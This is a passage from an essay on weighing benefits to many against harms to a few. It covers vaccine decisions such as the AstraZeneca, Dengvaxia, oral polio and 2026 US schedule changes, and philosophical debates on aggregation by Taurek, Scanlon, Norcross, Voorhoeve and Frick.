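Pharmaceutical Technology's *AstraZeneca Vaccine and Blood Clots* reports that Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, presented the comparison at a press briefing on 7 April 2021. The same day, the government's advisers, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), recommended that healthy adults under 30 have a vaccine other than AstraZeneca's where one was available. A month later, they extended the advice to healthy adults under 40.

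These estimates are rough, especially for young people. The Winton Centre assumed that the vaccine prevented 80 percent of intensive-care admissions at every age, and it smoothed the clotting rates across age bands because each band had few cases. The comparison also leaves out milder illness and, more importantly here, infections that vaccinated people do not pass on. The Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021) acknowledges that vaccines can benefit others as well as the recipient. The gap at ages 20 to 29 is only 0.3 per 100,000, so even a small benefit to others could have made up the difference.

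Britain did not have to decide how much that benefit was worth, because young people could protect others just as well with the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine. A country with only AstraZeneca doses had a harder choice. The EU's medicines regulator set no age limit, but estimated the benefits for different ages at high, medium and low infection rates (EMA 2021) and left each government to decide. Denmark stopped using the vaccine altogether. AstraZeneca withdrew it from the EU market in 2024, after newer vaccines had replaced it.

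The regulators' limits on individual risk would not have led to Britain's age rule. About a quarter of the early cases were fatal, so the risk of death for a person in their twenties was about 3 in a million, far below the British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. The case for the rule came from comparing benefit and harm separately for each age group.

With Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine made by the French company Sanofi, it was harder to tell who would benefit and who might be harmed. Dengue is a mosquito-borne disease caused by four related viruses, and a second infection is usually more dangerous than the first. The most likely explanation of the trial results is that the vaccine acts like a mild first infection. It protects people who have already had dengue, but in people who have not, the first real infection may behave like a second one.

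WHO's advisers on immunisation, known as SAGE, at first judged the dengue vaccine by its average effect. In April 2016 they told countries to consider it only in areas where at least 70 percent of the target age group had already had dengue, and not to use it where the share was below 50 percent, according to a background paper from WHO (2018). The Philippines vaccinated about 830,000 children. In November 2017 Sanofi published a new analysis of its trials that separated children by whether they had previously been infected. Among 9- to 16-year-olds who had been infected, vaccination cut the chance of going to hospital with dengue within five years from 1.88 to 0.38 percent. Among those who had not, it raised the chance from 1.09 to 1.57 percent.

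The previously infected children therefore gained 1.50 percentage points each, and the others lost 0.48. If p is the share of children already infected, the vaccine prevents more hospital cases than it causes whenever

1.50p > 0.48(1 − p)

which holds for any p above 24 percent. Wilder-Smith (2018), an infectious-disease specialist who presented the advisers' deliberations, gives the ratio for two kinds of area. Where 70 percent have had dengue, the vaccine prevents 7 hospital cases for each one it causes, and where 85 percent have, it prevents 18. For severe dengue in the second area the ratio is 10 to 1.

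The vaccine's expected benefits clearly exceeded its expected harms. But according to WHO's *Safety of dengue vaccine in the Philippines*, WHO's vaccine safety committee recommended in December 2017 that nobody without a previous infection receive it. SAGE then considered whether to vaccinate everyone in places with very high infection rates or test each person first, and in April 2018 it chose testing. Fondation Mérieux (2019), a French public health foundation, quotes SAGE's condition that countries introduce the vaccine only if they can minimise the risk to never-infected people. SAGE allowed vaccination without tests only where testing was impractical and at least 80 percent of children had been infected by the age of nine.

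Testing for previous infection can reduce the total benefit. Suppose that 85 percent of a million children have been infected before, and that a test correctly identifies 80 percent of them but wrongly identifies 2 percent of the other children as previously infected.

| Policy | Hospital cases prevented | Hospital cases caused | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate everyone | 12,750 | 720 | 12,030 |
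| Test first | 10,200 | 14 | 10,186 |

Under these assumptions, testing spares about 700 children a hospital stay that the vaccine would have caused, but about 2,550 others lose their protection. So SAGE gave more weight to harm caused by the vaccine than to harm from dengue. According to Infection Control Today, SAGE considered public confidence in vaccination, the conflict between benefit to a population and risk to an individual, and practical problems such as measuring infection rates that vary from place to place.

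An untested child in such an area has good reason to accept the vaccine, since the odds favour them. But those odds hold only while nobody has checked whether the child has been infected before. The parents of a never-infected child could fairly ask why a doctor did not check first.

Trust in vaccines in general fell steeply in the Philippines after the news about Dengvaxia, and the country had a large measles epidemic in 2019, although its low vaccination rates also had other causes. Sanofi has since stopped making Dengvaxia, citing low demand. In 2023 SAGE recommended a newer dengue vaccine, made by Takeda, for children in places with intense transmission, without requiring a test for past infection. The vaccine's effect on never-infected children remains uncertain for two of the four dengue viruses, so the argument that a favourable average justifies vaccination still matters.

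### Vaccinating one group to protect another

Rubella gives most children a mild rash, but infection early in pregnancy can kill the fetus or leave the baby deaf, blind or with a damaged heart. From 1970 Britain offered the vaccine to schoolgirls, so the girls who bore the vaccine's risk were those whose own future children would benefit. But the virus kept circulating among boys and younger children, and infected women who had missed the vaccine. The United States vaccinated young children of both sexes from 1969 to stop the virus from spreading. Britain followed in 1988 with the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine.

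A boy gains little from rubella vaccination alone, but the combined injection also protects him against measles, which can kill him. Combining the vaccines has thus let programmes meet Hansson's individualist standard while protecting unborn children from rubella.

Vaccinating too few children against rubella can be worse for pregnant women than vaccinating none. The virus spreads more slowly, so people who would have caught it in childhood may instead catch it as adults, including during pregnancy. In Greece, fewer than half of children had the vaccine for much of the 1980s, and at least 25 babies were born with rubella damage in a 1993 epidemic. For years, WHO told countries to begin vaccinating only if they could reach 80 percent of children. Its advisers dropped this condition in 2024 because they judged that the benefit of starting outweighed the danger to pregnancies.

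The question is sharper for influenza, because vaccinating a child often protects much older strangers. Britain began offering children a nasal spray vaccine in 2013, partly to protect them and partly because children spread the virus to older people, who are far more likely to die of it. The programme still covered toddlers and schoolchildren in the winter of 2025–26. Høeg and Kulldorff object that no randomised trial has shown that vaccinating children reduces either their own deaths and hospital stays or transmission to the elderly.

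Some trial evidence supports the indirect effect, though not for deaths among the old. In 2010 the Canadian doctor Mark Loeb and colleagues published a trial in Hutterite colonies, small farming communities that live largely apart. Some colonies gave their children flu vaccine and others gave them hepatitis A vaccine. Among people who had not had the study vaccine, 3.1 percent caught influenza in the flu-vaccine colonies and 7.6 percent in the others. The effect would probably be smaller in a city, which has far more contact with the outside world. Children also benefit directly. Høeg and Kulldorff themselves cite a review of trials which found that the vaccines reduce influenza in children, and about 89 percent of the American children who died of flu in the 2024–25 season were not fully vaccinated.

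With chickenpox, the concern was that protecting children might harm adults. The virus stays in the body after childhood infection and can return decades later as shingles, a painful rash. JCVI (2024) describes the theory of exogenous boosting, that adults who meet children with chickenpox renew their immunity and so avoid shingles. Under the assumptions of the time, middle-aged adults would lose this boost for as long as 20 years if a vaccine removed chickenpox. These adults were also too young for the shingles vaccine, which JCVI recommended for people in their seventies.

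Around 2010, JCVI decided not to vaccinate children against chickenpox. According to Cambridge Public Health's *England is set to introduce a varicella vaccine*, most models predicted that the extra shingles would outweigh the chickenpox prevented, making the programme poor value. In effect, Britain let children keep catching a preventable disease because their infections might protect their parents from shingles, without asking the children and probably without many parents knowing the reason.

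The models' estimates depended on how long a boost lasts, and their assumptions about this varied widely. American doctors had vaccinated children since 1995 without the clear jump in shingles that the models predicted, and later studies pointed to a weaker effect. JCVI's sub-committee reviewed the evidence in 2022 and 2023, and in November 2023 the committee recommended two doses, at 12 and 18 months, according to UKHSA's *JCVI recommends adding chickenpox vaccine to childhood immunisation programme* (2023). The programme began in January 2026. Oxford Vaccine Group's *Chickenpox (varicella) vaccine* describes a catch-up from November 2026 for children born between January 2020 and August 2022. Most older children have already had chickenpox.

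Oral polio vaccine can be given without needles, and it contains a weakened virus that grows in the gut and can spread to other people. This spread can immunise people who missed the vaccine. But the virus paralyses the recipient about once in 2.7 million doses. Where many children lack immunity, it can also circulate for a year or more, regain the ability to paralyse, and harm people who never had a dose.

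Wild polio stopped spreading in the United States in 1979, yet the oral vaccine paralysed about eight Americans a year for most of the next two decades. Health officials accepted this to keep the population immune to imported virus, until the country switched fully to an injected killed-virus vaccine in 2000. Poorer countries have continued to use the oral vaccine because it is cheaper and does more to stop the virus from spreading through the gut. Worldwide, wild polio has fallen from an estimated 350,000 cases of paralysis in 1988 to 99 recorded cases in 2024.

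Vaccine-derived strains of poliovirus now cause more paralysis than the wild virus. In 2020 they paralysed more than 1,000 people, compared with 140 for wild polio. Most of the strains were type 2, one of the virus's three types. Health authorities had dropped type 2 from routine oral vaccination in 2016 because the wild form had disappeared and only the vaccine still caused type 2 disease. But strains from earlier doses survived and spread among children born after the change. Campaigns to stop these outbreaks used the old type 2 vaccine, which also started some new outbreaks. Since 2021 health workers have mostly used a redesigned version that is less likely to become dangerous.

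Outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio continued in 2025, mainly in Africa, and the international eradication programme now aims to end type 2 outbreaks by 2029. People paralysed by these strains are harmed by a vaccine they did not receive, though the vaccination of other children may have protected them from wild polio.

### Recent US decisions

In January 2026 the United States tried to shorten the list of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating all children. Høeg and Kulldorff proposed keeping 11 diseases on the list and moving others, including rotavirus and influenza, to "shared clinical decision-making", in which a family decides after talking to a doctor. Insurers would still pay for those vaccines. According to HHS, the US health department, acting CDC director Jim O'Neill accepted the proposal and said a more focused schedule would improve public confidence.

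Their main test is whether the child gains. Where a disease is rarely serious, as with hepatitis A in the United States, they argue that even a small risk from the vaccine can outweigh its benefit to the child. They still consider the protection of others, listing the child's risk of transmitting the disease among the factors for doctor and parents to discuss. But under a routine recommendation, the benefit to an elderly neighbour counts automatically, whereas in a private discussion it counts only if the parents choose to give it weight.

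Høeg and Kulldorff do consider the whole population when they keep the chickenpox vaccine on the list. They warn that coverage of 60 to 80 percent could lead people to catch the disease when they are older and it is more dangerous. The same mechanism applies to rubella, and they keep that vaccine too.

They also argue that a shorter list would protect others by restoring trust. Vaccination against measles, mumps and rubella fell from 95.2 percent in the 2019–20 school year to 92.7 percent in 2023–24, and they quote Danish officials who feared that adding a less important vaccine could lower uptake of the rest. They may be right, but a comparison with Denmark cannot show that removing recommendations would raise uptake in the United States, where parents may instead conclude that the dropped vaccines were unsafe. For at least one vaccine, the lost benefit would also be large. Rotavirus vaccination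 prevents an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 hospital stays among young American children each year, while vaccinating every infant would cause about 35 to 75 bowel obstructions a year at the newer vaccines' rate of 1 or 2 per 100,000.

On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked the new schedule and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointment of 13 people to ACIP. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the administration appealed only the ruling on the appointments. When the appeals court heard the case on 6 October, the committee had not met since Murphy's order.

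In August President Trump repeated most of the proposal in an executive order, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). He made "maximal parental choice" federal policy, asked the Justice Department to support lawsuits against state vaccination requirements that conflict with parental or religious rights, and recommended splitting MMR into three injections once companies sell them in the country. With separate injections, the boy's rubella dose would be judged by itself, and it benefits him little.

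The Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) notes that the order cannot change the schedule; only the CDC director can, after an open ACIP meeting. *An executive order, a confirmed director, and 20 straight months of measles* (2026), from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, adds that no company makes the single injections for the US market and that 30 states had stopped relying solely on CDC's advice. The administration's stated policy therefore gives less weight to protecting others, but the blocked changes to the national schedule have no legal force. The dispute still matters to families because many federal and state laws, including rules on what insurers must cover, refer to CDC's or ACIP's recommendations (Congressional Research Service).

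### Compensation for vaccine injuries

Many countries compensate people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. West Germany started doing so in 1961, and by 2018 about 25 countries, most of them rich, had such schemes. These schemes put part of the Kaldor-Hicks test into practice, because the people who benefit from vaccination actually compensate some of those it injures.

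The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has taken claims since 1988. Congress created it after lawsuits had driven manufacturers out of the market and threatened supplies. Buyers pay into a fund through a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, or $2.25 for MMR. An injured person files a claim against the government in a special court instead of first suing the company. If the injury appears on an official table and began within a set time after the dose, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the claimant must show that the vaccine was the more likely cause. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death.

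About one person receives compensation for every million doses distributed. A million doses against a single disease bring the fund $750,000, and the average award is a little over $400,000, so the fund runs a surplus. Some critics take the surplus as evidence that the court is too strict. The death payment is also much smaller than the $14.2 million the Department of Transportation uses as the value of a statistical life, though the two figures measure different things.

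COVID-19 vaccines fell under a separate US programme for emergencies, which gives claimants one year to apply and pays nothing for pain and suffering. By 2025 it had paid only a few dozen of more than 10,000 claims. Britain pays a single tax-free sum of £120,000, and only to people whom a vaccine has left at least 60 percent disabled, or to the families of those it killed. That sum may be far too small for someone who needs lifelong care. Most of Britain's payments for COVID-19 vaccines have gone to people harmed by AstraZeneca's.

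Both the British scheme and the older US programme also cover people who caught polio from someone else's oral vaccine. Most countries that still rely on the oral vaccine have no such scheme, although unvaccinated people there are the most likely to need compensation.

### Why netting works better for vaccines

Once a vaccine programme is large, there are enough injuries to estimate how often they occur. The trials before RotaShield was licensed found intussusception in 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others, a difference that could easily have been chance. By the end of 1999, doctors had reported 112 cases, and investigators could compare vaccinated with unvaccinated infants. The statistical error in a rate shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a rate based on 100 cases is accurate to within about 20 percent, if investigators find all the cases.

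CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* describes an October 2026 HHS proposal to pay doctors for reporting adverse events. This should bring in more reports, but a report shows only that an illness followed a dose, not that the dose caused it. In 1999 reports prompted concern, but it took studies with a comparison group to establish the rate of harm.

The harm from most vaccines also has an upper limit, since a dose can injure only the person who receives it. If Britain had given the AstraZeneca vaccine to all of its roughly 53 million adults, and all of them had faced the same risk as people in their twenties, about 580 would have suffered serious clotting. The true number might be two or three times higher, but it could not be in the millions.

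Health authorities can also change course quickly. American doctors stopped using RotaShield within a year of its licence, and JCVI changed its advice on AstraZeneca's vaccine within weeks of the first reports of clots. Stopping limits the harm from an early mistake, so officials can begin with an uncertain estimate and improve it. However, the Filipino children who had Dengvaxia before their first dengue infection still face a greater danger from the disease.

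Oral polio vaccine lacks two of these advantages. Its virus can spread far beyond the people who receive it, so the number of doses does not limit the number of victims. Stopping vaccination does not end the harm either, because strains from old doses can keep spreading and paralyse children born years later, as happened after the type 2 vaccine was withdrawn in 2016.

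## Can benefits to many people outweigh deaths among a few?

Most of the vaccine decisions compared harms of a similar kind. A rotavirus vaccine prevents some hospital stays and causes others, so health authorities could mostly compare the number of people spared with the number harmed. In other decisions, a few people would die while a great many gained something small, such as a shorter journey or a cheaper product. Netting treats both kinds of decision alike because it relies on aggregation, which means adding up separate people's claims so that many smaller ones can outweigh a few larger ones. A person's claim is their moral reason for wanting help or protection, and it is stronger the more they stand to lose.

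### Taurek's coin toss

Suppose six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs a fifth of it. Most people would save the five. The philosopher Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that nobody has a duty to do so.

Taurek imagines a drug that can save either David or five other people. If David owns the drug, he does nothing wrong by saving his own life with it. A friend who owned it could therefore give it to David, since the friend may care about David's life as much as David does. But friendship can't cancel a serious duty. If the five had a contract for the drug, the friend would have to deliver it to them. Taurek concludes that, without such a contract, there was no duty to save the five. Someone with no ties to any of the six could toss a coin to give each of them an even chance, and Taurek would do the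 same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

Taurek asks for whom five deaths would be worse than one. Each of the five would lose their life, just as the one person would, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. Similarly, many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine that anyone feels.

*Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) examines Taurek's argument that we may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life, because the arm's owner could permissibly make that choice. Parfit asks whether we are in the owner's position. An obvious difference is that our own arm is not at stake. Many people think morality lets us put our own bodies ahead of a stranger's greater need, but that permission may not extend to someone who would lose nothing.

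The coin toss also saves fewer people on average, three of the six instead of the five who would live if they got the drug. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who is equally likely to be any of the six, would have a 5 in 6 chance of living if the drug went to the five and a 1 in 2 chance with the coin toss. This is a good reason for a public health service to save the greater number, since it sets its rules before most of its patients fall ill, but it gives David no reason to agree once he knows he is the one who would die.

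Many people give some weight to equal chances. In 1996 the American doctor Peter Ubel and colleagues asked people to choose between two screening tests for colon cancer on a fixed budget. One test could reach everybody and prevent 1,000 deaths, while the other could reach only half the population and prevent 1,100. The test for everybody won the support of 56 percent of prospective jurors and 53 percent of medical ethicists. These respondents gave up about a tenth of the lives that could be saved in exchange for equal access, whereas tossing a coin to decide whether to save fifty people or one would give up about half on average.

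### Scanlon's transmitter room

Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Its best-known defender, T. M. Scanlon, gave the example of Jones, a television technician, in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. After an accident in the transmitter room, Jones is receiving extremely painful electric shocks, and the only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. Scanlon argued that we should rescue Jones, however many millions are watching. On this view, each person can object to a principle only on their own behalf, and no viewer would suffer anything close to what Jones is suffering.

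The same one-to-one comparison has trouble explaining why rescuers should save five strangers rather than one, because each of the five has a complaint only as strong as the one stranger's. Scanlon at first treated the extra people as a tie-breaker. The philosopher Michael Otsuka objected that no single member of the larger group has a stronger reason than the person left behind, so Scanlon's argument implicitly combined their reasons.

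Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, gives up the one-to-one comparison. He argues that anyone who objects to a principle must consider the reasons of everybody it affects, and that one person can add several of these reasons together, just as a father has more reason to go home early if both his wife and his daughter want him there. Suppose rescuers can save either A, B and C or W, X, Y and Z, and W objects to a principle that lets them save the three. The reasons of X, Y and Z balance those of A, B and C, so nothing is left to balance W's own reason. X, Y and Z can each argue the same, so if the rescuers save the three, they wrong each of the four.

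This answers Taurek about who could complain, but only when everyone stands to lose the same thing. To compare deaths with paralysis, Scanlon would need to know how many cases of paralysis balance one death, and he knows of no satisfactory general account of such trade-offs.

Scanlon also explains the transmitter room differently now. A broadcaster that has sold people the match owes them an uninterrupted picture, and should consider the number of viewers when scheduling routine repairs. Jones's agony removes that obligation, so the viewers have no claims to add together. On this view, whether a claim counts depends on the decision and the relationships between the people involved, as well as on how much each stands to lose. This fits ordinary judgment better but makes it harder to predict which claims will count.

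### From headaches to a death

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends full aggregation and accepts its least popular result, that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one person's death. He argues that one death is better than some very large number of severe mutilations, which are better than some larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to headaches. Since "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), one death is better than enough headaches.

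Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny a step in the chain or give up transitivity. Denying the top step means holding that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everybody else alive, and denying a lower step looks no easier. To show the problem with giving up transitivity, Norcross describes a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs better than the headaches and the headaches better than the death, then whatever the driver chooses, another option would have been better.

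Norcross adds that most of us already trade lives for small benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many American lives each year and cost drivers only convenience, yet few people think the government is wrong not to impose one. Norcross finds no relevant difference between this and the headaches. Nobody can name the victims in advance, but a law to execute two people picked at random next week would be no better than one that named them today. Not all the victims voted for the system or accepted the risk, because some are children and some die from exhaust fumes. The distinction between killing and letting die also has little effect on our intuition about the headaches. Most people would be appalled by someone who walked past a drowning baby to catch a train and deliver a headache cure to the next town, even though that person only let the baby die.

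The speed limit is weaker evidence than it looks. A driver who saves ten minutes on each of 250 working days a year gains about 1,700 hours over forty years, or roughly a hundred waking days, which is a much larger benefit than being spared a headache. Roads also carry food and ambulances. And most of the people who gain from faster roads share the risk of dying on them, whereas the headache sufferers are spared pain at the risk of someone else's life.

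A later paper, *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998), uses risk as the middle link. It is better that one person die than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill about five of them. It is also better that five million people run that risk than that they all have a headache for a day. People seem to accept this when they risk a fatal crash by driving to a pharmacy for painkillers. Together these claims imply that one death is better than five million headaches. The argument has only two steps, but the first is based on how many people the risk would kill and the second on how the risk looks to each person alone, so a critic can accept both and deny that they combine.

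### Counting only strong claims

Most people seem to want a position between Taurek's and Norcross's. They would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but would not let one person die to spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a rule that fits both judgments, Aggregate Relevant Claims. Each person's claim is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be, much as under prioritarian weighting. The decision-maker discards any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it. The remaining claims are "relevant", and the right choice is the one that satisfies those with the greatest total strength.

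The threshold between relevant and irrelevant claims could easily be arbitrary. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, ties it to what a person could reasonably want for themselves. Somebody might be permitted to save themselves from life in bed rather than save a stranger's life, but not to save themselves from a headache instead. Taurek's argument about the arm also starts from what the person at risk may choose, but it concludes that an outsider has no duty to save the greater number, while Voorhoeve infers only which claims an outsider should count.

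The table below shows the choice between saving 10 people from death and helping another group instead. It assumes that one death is as bad as five cases of paralysis or 100,000 mild headaches. Without aggregation, the rule is to satisfy the strongest single claim, and to toss a coin if the strongest claims are equal.

| The other group | Total, in deaths | Full aggregation | Limited aggregation | No aggregation |
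|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people facing death | 100 | Save the 100 | Save the 100 | Toss a coin |
| 200 people facing paralysis | 40 | Save the 200 | Save the 200 | Save the 10 |
| 10 million people with headaches | 100 | Help the 10 million | Save the 10 | Save the 10 |
| 40 people facing paralysis and 10 million with headaches | 108 | Help the larger group | Save the 10 | Save the 10 |

The last row most resembles real policy, because most programmes bring large benefits to some people and small ones to others. Under limited aggregation, the headaches don't count, so the comparison is between 8 and 10. Without any aggregation, the 10 would come first even if a billion people faced paralysis, which few philosophers accept.

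Under full aggregation, giving each headache a smaller value only raises the number needed to outweigh a death, so it does not avoid the result in the third row. Cost-benefit analysis implies an exchange rate between headaches and deaths whether or not officials state it. If people would pay $10 to avoid a headache, then at the American value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million, 1.42 million headaches count as much as one death.

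The case for limited aggregation rests heavily on intuition. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) cites survey data from Voorhoeve to support the claim that many people hold both judgments. But people are bad at imagining very large numbers, so a defender of full aggregation can say that we refuse to add up billions of headaches because we can't picture them.

### Problems with limited aggregation

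The best-known objections to the relevance view come from cases with three groups. Suppose that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, and that mild impairments are irrelevant when weighed against a death. Then we should prevent 10 severe impairments rather than one death, 100 mild impairments rather than 10 severe ones, and one death rather than 100 mild impairments, which is a cycle. Supporters of the relevance view reply that it would be disrespectful to let somebody die in order to prevent mild impairments, but not in order to prevent severe ones, so when all three groups are present we should help the people facing severe impairment. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with such cycles fails. Tomlin finds the supporters' replies convincing, but raises a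 different problem about groups whose members have claims of different strengths.

A lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or 10 facing severe impairment, and sets off for the 100. Then the crew learns that one of the 100 is dying. If claims count only when they are relevant to the strongest claim in the whole situation, the mild impairments no longer count. The 10 severe impairments now outweigh the one death, so the crew must turn around. The group of 100 has become a lower priority because one of its members is in greater danger.

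Supporters could instead compare each claim only with the strongest one on the other side. Suppose one dying person competes with 10 people facing severe impairment, and the 10 only just outweigh the death. One person facing mild impairment then joins the dying person, and a billion people facing mild impairment join the 10. The one added claim counts because it is compared with a severe impairment, while the billion added claims don't count because they are compared with a death. The single extra claim can therefore change the decision in favour of the smaller group. Tomlin accepted the relevance view before working out these cases, then gave it up.

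Mann's *The relevance view* defends this second version, which compares claims only across the two sides. A supporter can say that a claim's relevance always depended on the claims it competes with. The billion want help at a dying person's expense and the one newcomer does not, so it isn't strange that their claims have different force. This explains the result but doesn't make it much easier to accept. Mann (2026) later developed the view further.

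Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, generalised the difficulty into what he called a fatal dilemma. Some versions of limited aggregation let a losing group overtake a winning one even though it gains fewer and weaker claims, much as with the billion. In other versions, two winning groups can lose when combined against the two groups they beat. This second problem also arises with Tomlin's exchange rates, under which ten severe impairments beat one death and ten mild impairments beat one severe impairment. When the two winning groups are combined against the two losing groups, the ten mild impairments no longer count because they now compete with a death. The death and the single severe impairment may then together outweigh the ten severe impairments. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, replies that the dilemma is neither fatal nor really a dilemma.

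Another repair is to match claims one at a time. Tomlin credits a version to the philosopher Victor Tadros, and Van Gils developed one called Sequential Claims-Matching. The decision-maker takes the strongest claim, checks whether the other side has enough relevant claims to balance it, sets the matched claims aside, and repeats this with the next strongest. The lifeboat then stays on course, because the 10 severe impairments balance the death and nothing is left to balance the 100 mild impairments. But Tomlin worries that if the lives on each side balanced exactly, one person's headache could decide who lives. In *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, Hart argues that both matching claims and using a single threshold for the whole decision require giving up intuitions elsewhere to get the expected answer about ties, and proposes a way to save the relevance view.

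Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, raises a problem about repeated choices, which matters more for regulators. In the example, each press of a button spares a million people a migraine and gives one person, always the same one, a one-in-a-million chance of death. A single press looks acceptable. After three million presses, three trillion migraines have been prevented, but that person has about a 95 percent chance of being dead. Most supporters of limited aggregation would forbid that exchange if it were offered all at once.

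Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the problem doesn't depend on risk, and traces it to the assumption that a series of permissible choices must be permissible as a whole. Wu rejects that assumption, partly because it conflicts with common views about what people may do for themselves. That may save the theory, but an agency that approves thousands of small hazards one by one still has to decide whether to assess them separately or together. Tomlin suggests applying the relevance view to a whole policy or sequence of decisions, so that the repeated presses would be judged together.

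### Strong and weak claims in medicine

In medical decisions, the size of each person's benefit and the number of people who benefit need to be considered separately. A treatment that gives 100 million people one extra hour of life each adds about 11,400 years of life in total, as does one that gives 285 people forty years each. The two are equally good under full aggregation, but under limited aggregation only the second could justify letting somebody die, because a claim to one more hour of life is far weaker than a claim against early death.

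The vaccine cases are easier than they first appear because full and limited aggregation agree on them. A vaccine that saves 17 children in every 10,000 and kills one has deaths on both sides, and preventing paralysis or heart damage is also a strong claim. The two views disagree when the benefit is a milder rash, a shorter wait for an appointment or a better return for shareholders, because limited aggregation would not let any number of these count against deaths.

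However, people who would gain from what is labelled "convenience" or "faster research" can have strong claims. If a new medicine would save 1,200 lives a year, approving it a month earlier would save about 100 people, whose claims are as strong as anyone's. If it would only replace two tablets a day with one, a month's delay would harm patients very little. A scientist's wish to publish first is a weak claim whatever the medicine does.

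In 1990 the US state of Oregon tried full aggregation when it ranked medical treatments by cost and benefit to decide which ones its public insurance would cover. The first draft placed capping a tooth with an exposed nerve slightly above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, in which a pregnancy grows outside the womb and can kill the mother. More than 100 people could have their teeth capped for the price of one operation. Officials withdrew the list after public objections and gave life-saving treatment more priority. Poor data were partly to blame, but many people clearly thought that capping any number of teeth should not take priority over saving a life.

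Replacing such a list with limited aggregation is harder than it sounds. Tomlin imagines a hospital with $1 million, two patients who each need a $500,000 life-saving operation, and a billion people who each want a headache pill that costs a tenth of a cent. Voorhoeve's rule applies to claims that cannot both be met, but this hospital could treat any two of these people, so the rule needs an extension. The simplest extension gives a bad result when the strongest claim has already been met. Suppose the hospital can save a dying patient cheaply, and must then choose between a few very expensive treatments for severe impairment and many cheap ones for mild impairment. If the dying patient's claim still rules out the mild cases, the hospital will buy the expensive treatments because of someone it has already saved. It makes more sense to discard weak claims only while the stronger claim remains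 unmet.

Small ailments can also add up within one life. Decades of untreated minor pain may be serious enough to weigh against a death, and people who pay for a health service in advance may reasonably want it to cover such pain. Both arguments support some spending on minor illness without adding together different people's minor pains.

All of this concerns whom to help. Tomlin notes that someone who thinks curing enough headaches could outweigh a rescue can still think it wrong to kill a person to cure those headaches. This distinction matters for vaccines and drugs, whose side effects can kill people who might otherwise have lived. WHO's advisers made a similar distinction about the dengue vaccine.

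### When the harm is a mass death

If a disaster could kill a million people, there are large numbers on both sides, and we have to give weight to the number of deaths to treat it as worse than an ordinary accident. Rejecting aggregation seems to protect a lone victim best, because no number of viewers can outweigh the harm to Jones. But on Taurek's view, a million deaths are no worse than one, except for the people who die, and a rescuer with no special duties would toss a coin between saving one person and saving a million.

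Full and limited aggregation give the same answer when lives are at stake on both sides. In the invented government programme, limited aggregation therefore adds up the 100 lives saved and the 10 expected deaths a year, just as netting does. Objections to the programme must rest on something else, such as how the risk is distributed or whether those exposed agreed to it.

The two views give different answers again when the benefits are small. At the table's exchange rate, sparing each of the world's 8 billion people thirteen headaches would be worth slightly more than a million lives, so under full aggregation it would justify a disaster that killed a million people. Under limited aggregation, it would not justify even one death. Limited aggregation does still count large benefits short of saving lives. If five cases of paralysis are as bad as one death, preventing more than five million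 cases would outweigh the million deaths.

Now suppose the invented programme saved no lives but spared 100 million people a headache each year. Under full aggregation, this benefit would be worth 1,000 lives a year, against the 10 expected deaths. Limited aggregation would rule out the programme if the claims against it were measured by the deaths in the disaster. But each exposed person has only a 2 in a million chance a year of dying in the disaster, and if their claims are measured by that chance, avoiding a headache may be a strong enough claim to count.

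## Does it matter that each person faces only a small chance of harm?

Whether a headache can be weighed against a risk of death depends on how strong a complaint people have against that risk. Before a disaster, a person put at risk by the hypothetical programme can complain only of a tiny chance of dying, but afterwards each victim could complain of death.

Ex ante contractualism measures complaints by people's prospects, so it multiplies the harm by its probability. Ex post contractualism measures them by how people end up. The two views give the same answer when everybody knows who will suffer, but they differ on activities that are nearly safe for each person but almost certain to hurt somebody, including most transport and much of medicine.

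### Frick's three vaccines

The best-known defence of the ex ante view comes from the philosopher Johann Frick. In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), he imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| Paralysing | Every child survives, but with one leg permanently paralysed |
| Random failure | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a separate 0.1% chance that the vaccine fails and the child dies |
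| Genetic failure | 999,000 children survive unharmed, and 1,000 known children die because the vaccine cannot work with their genes |

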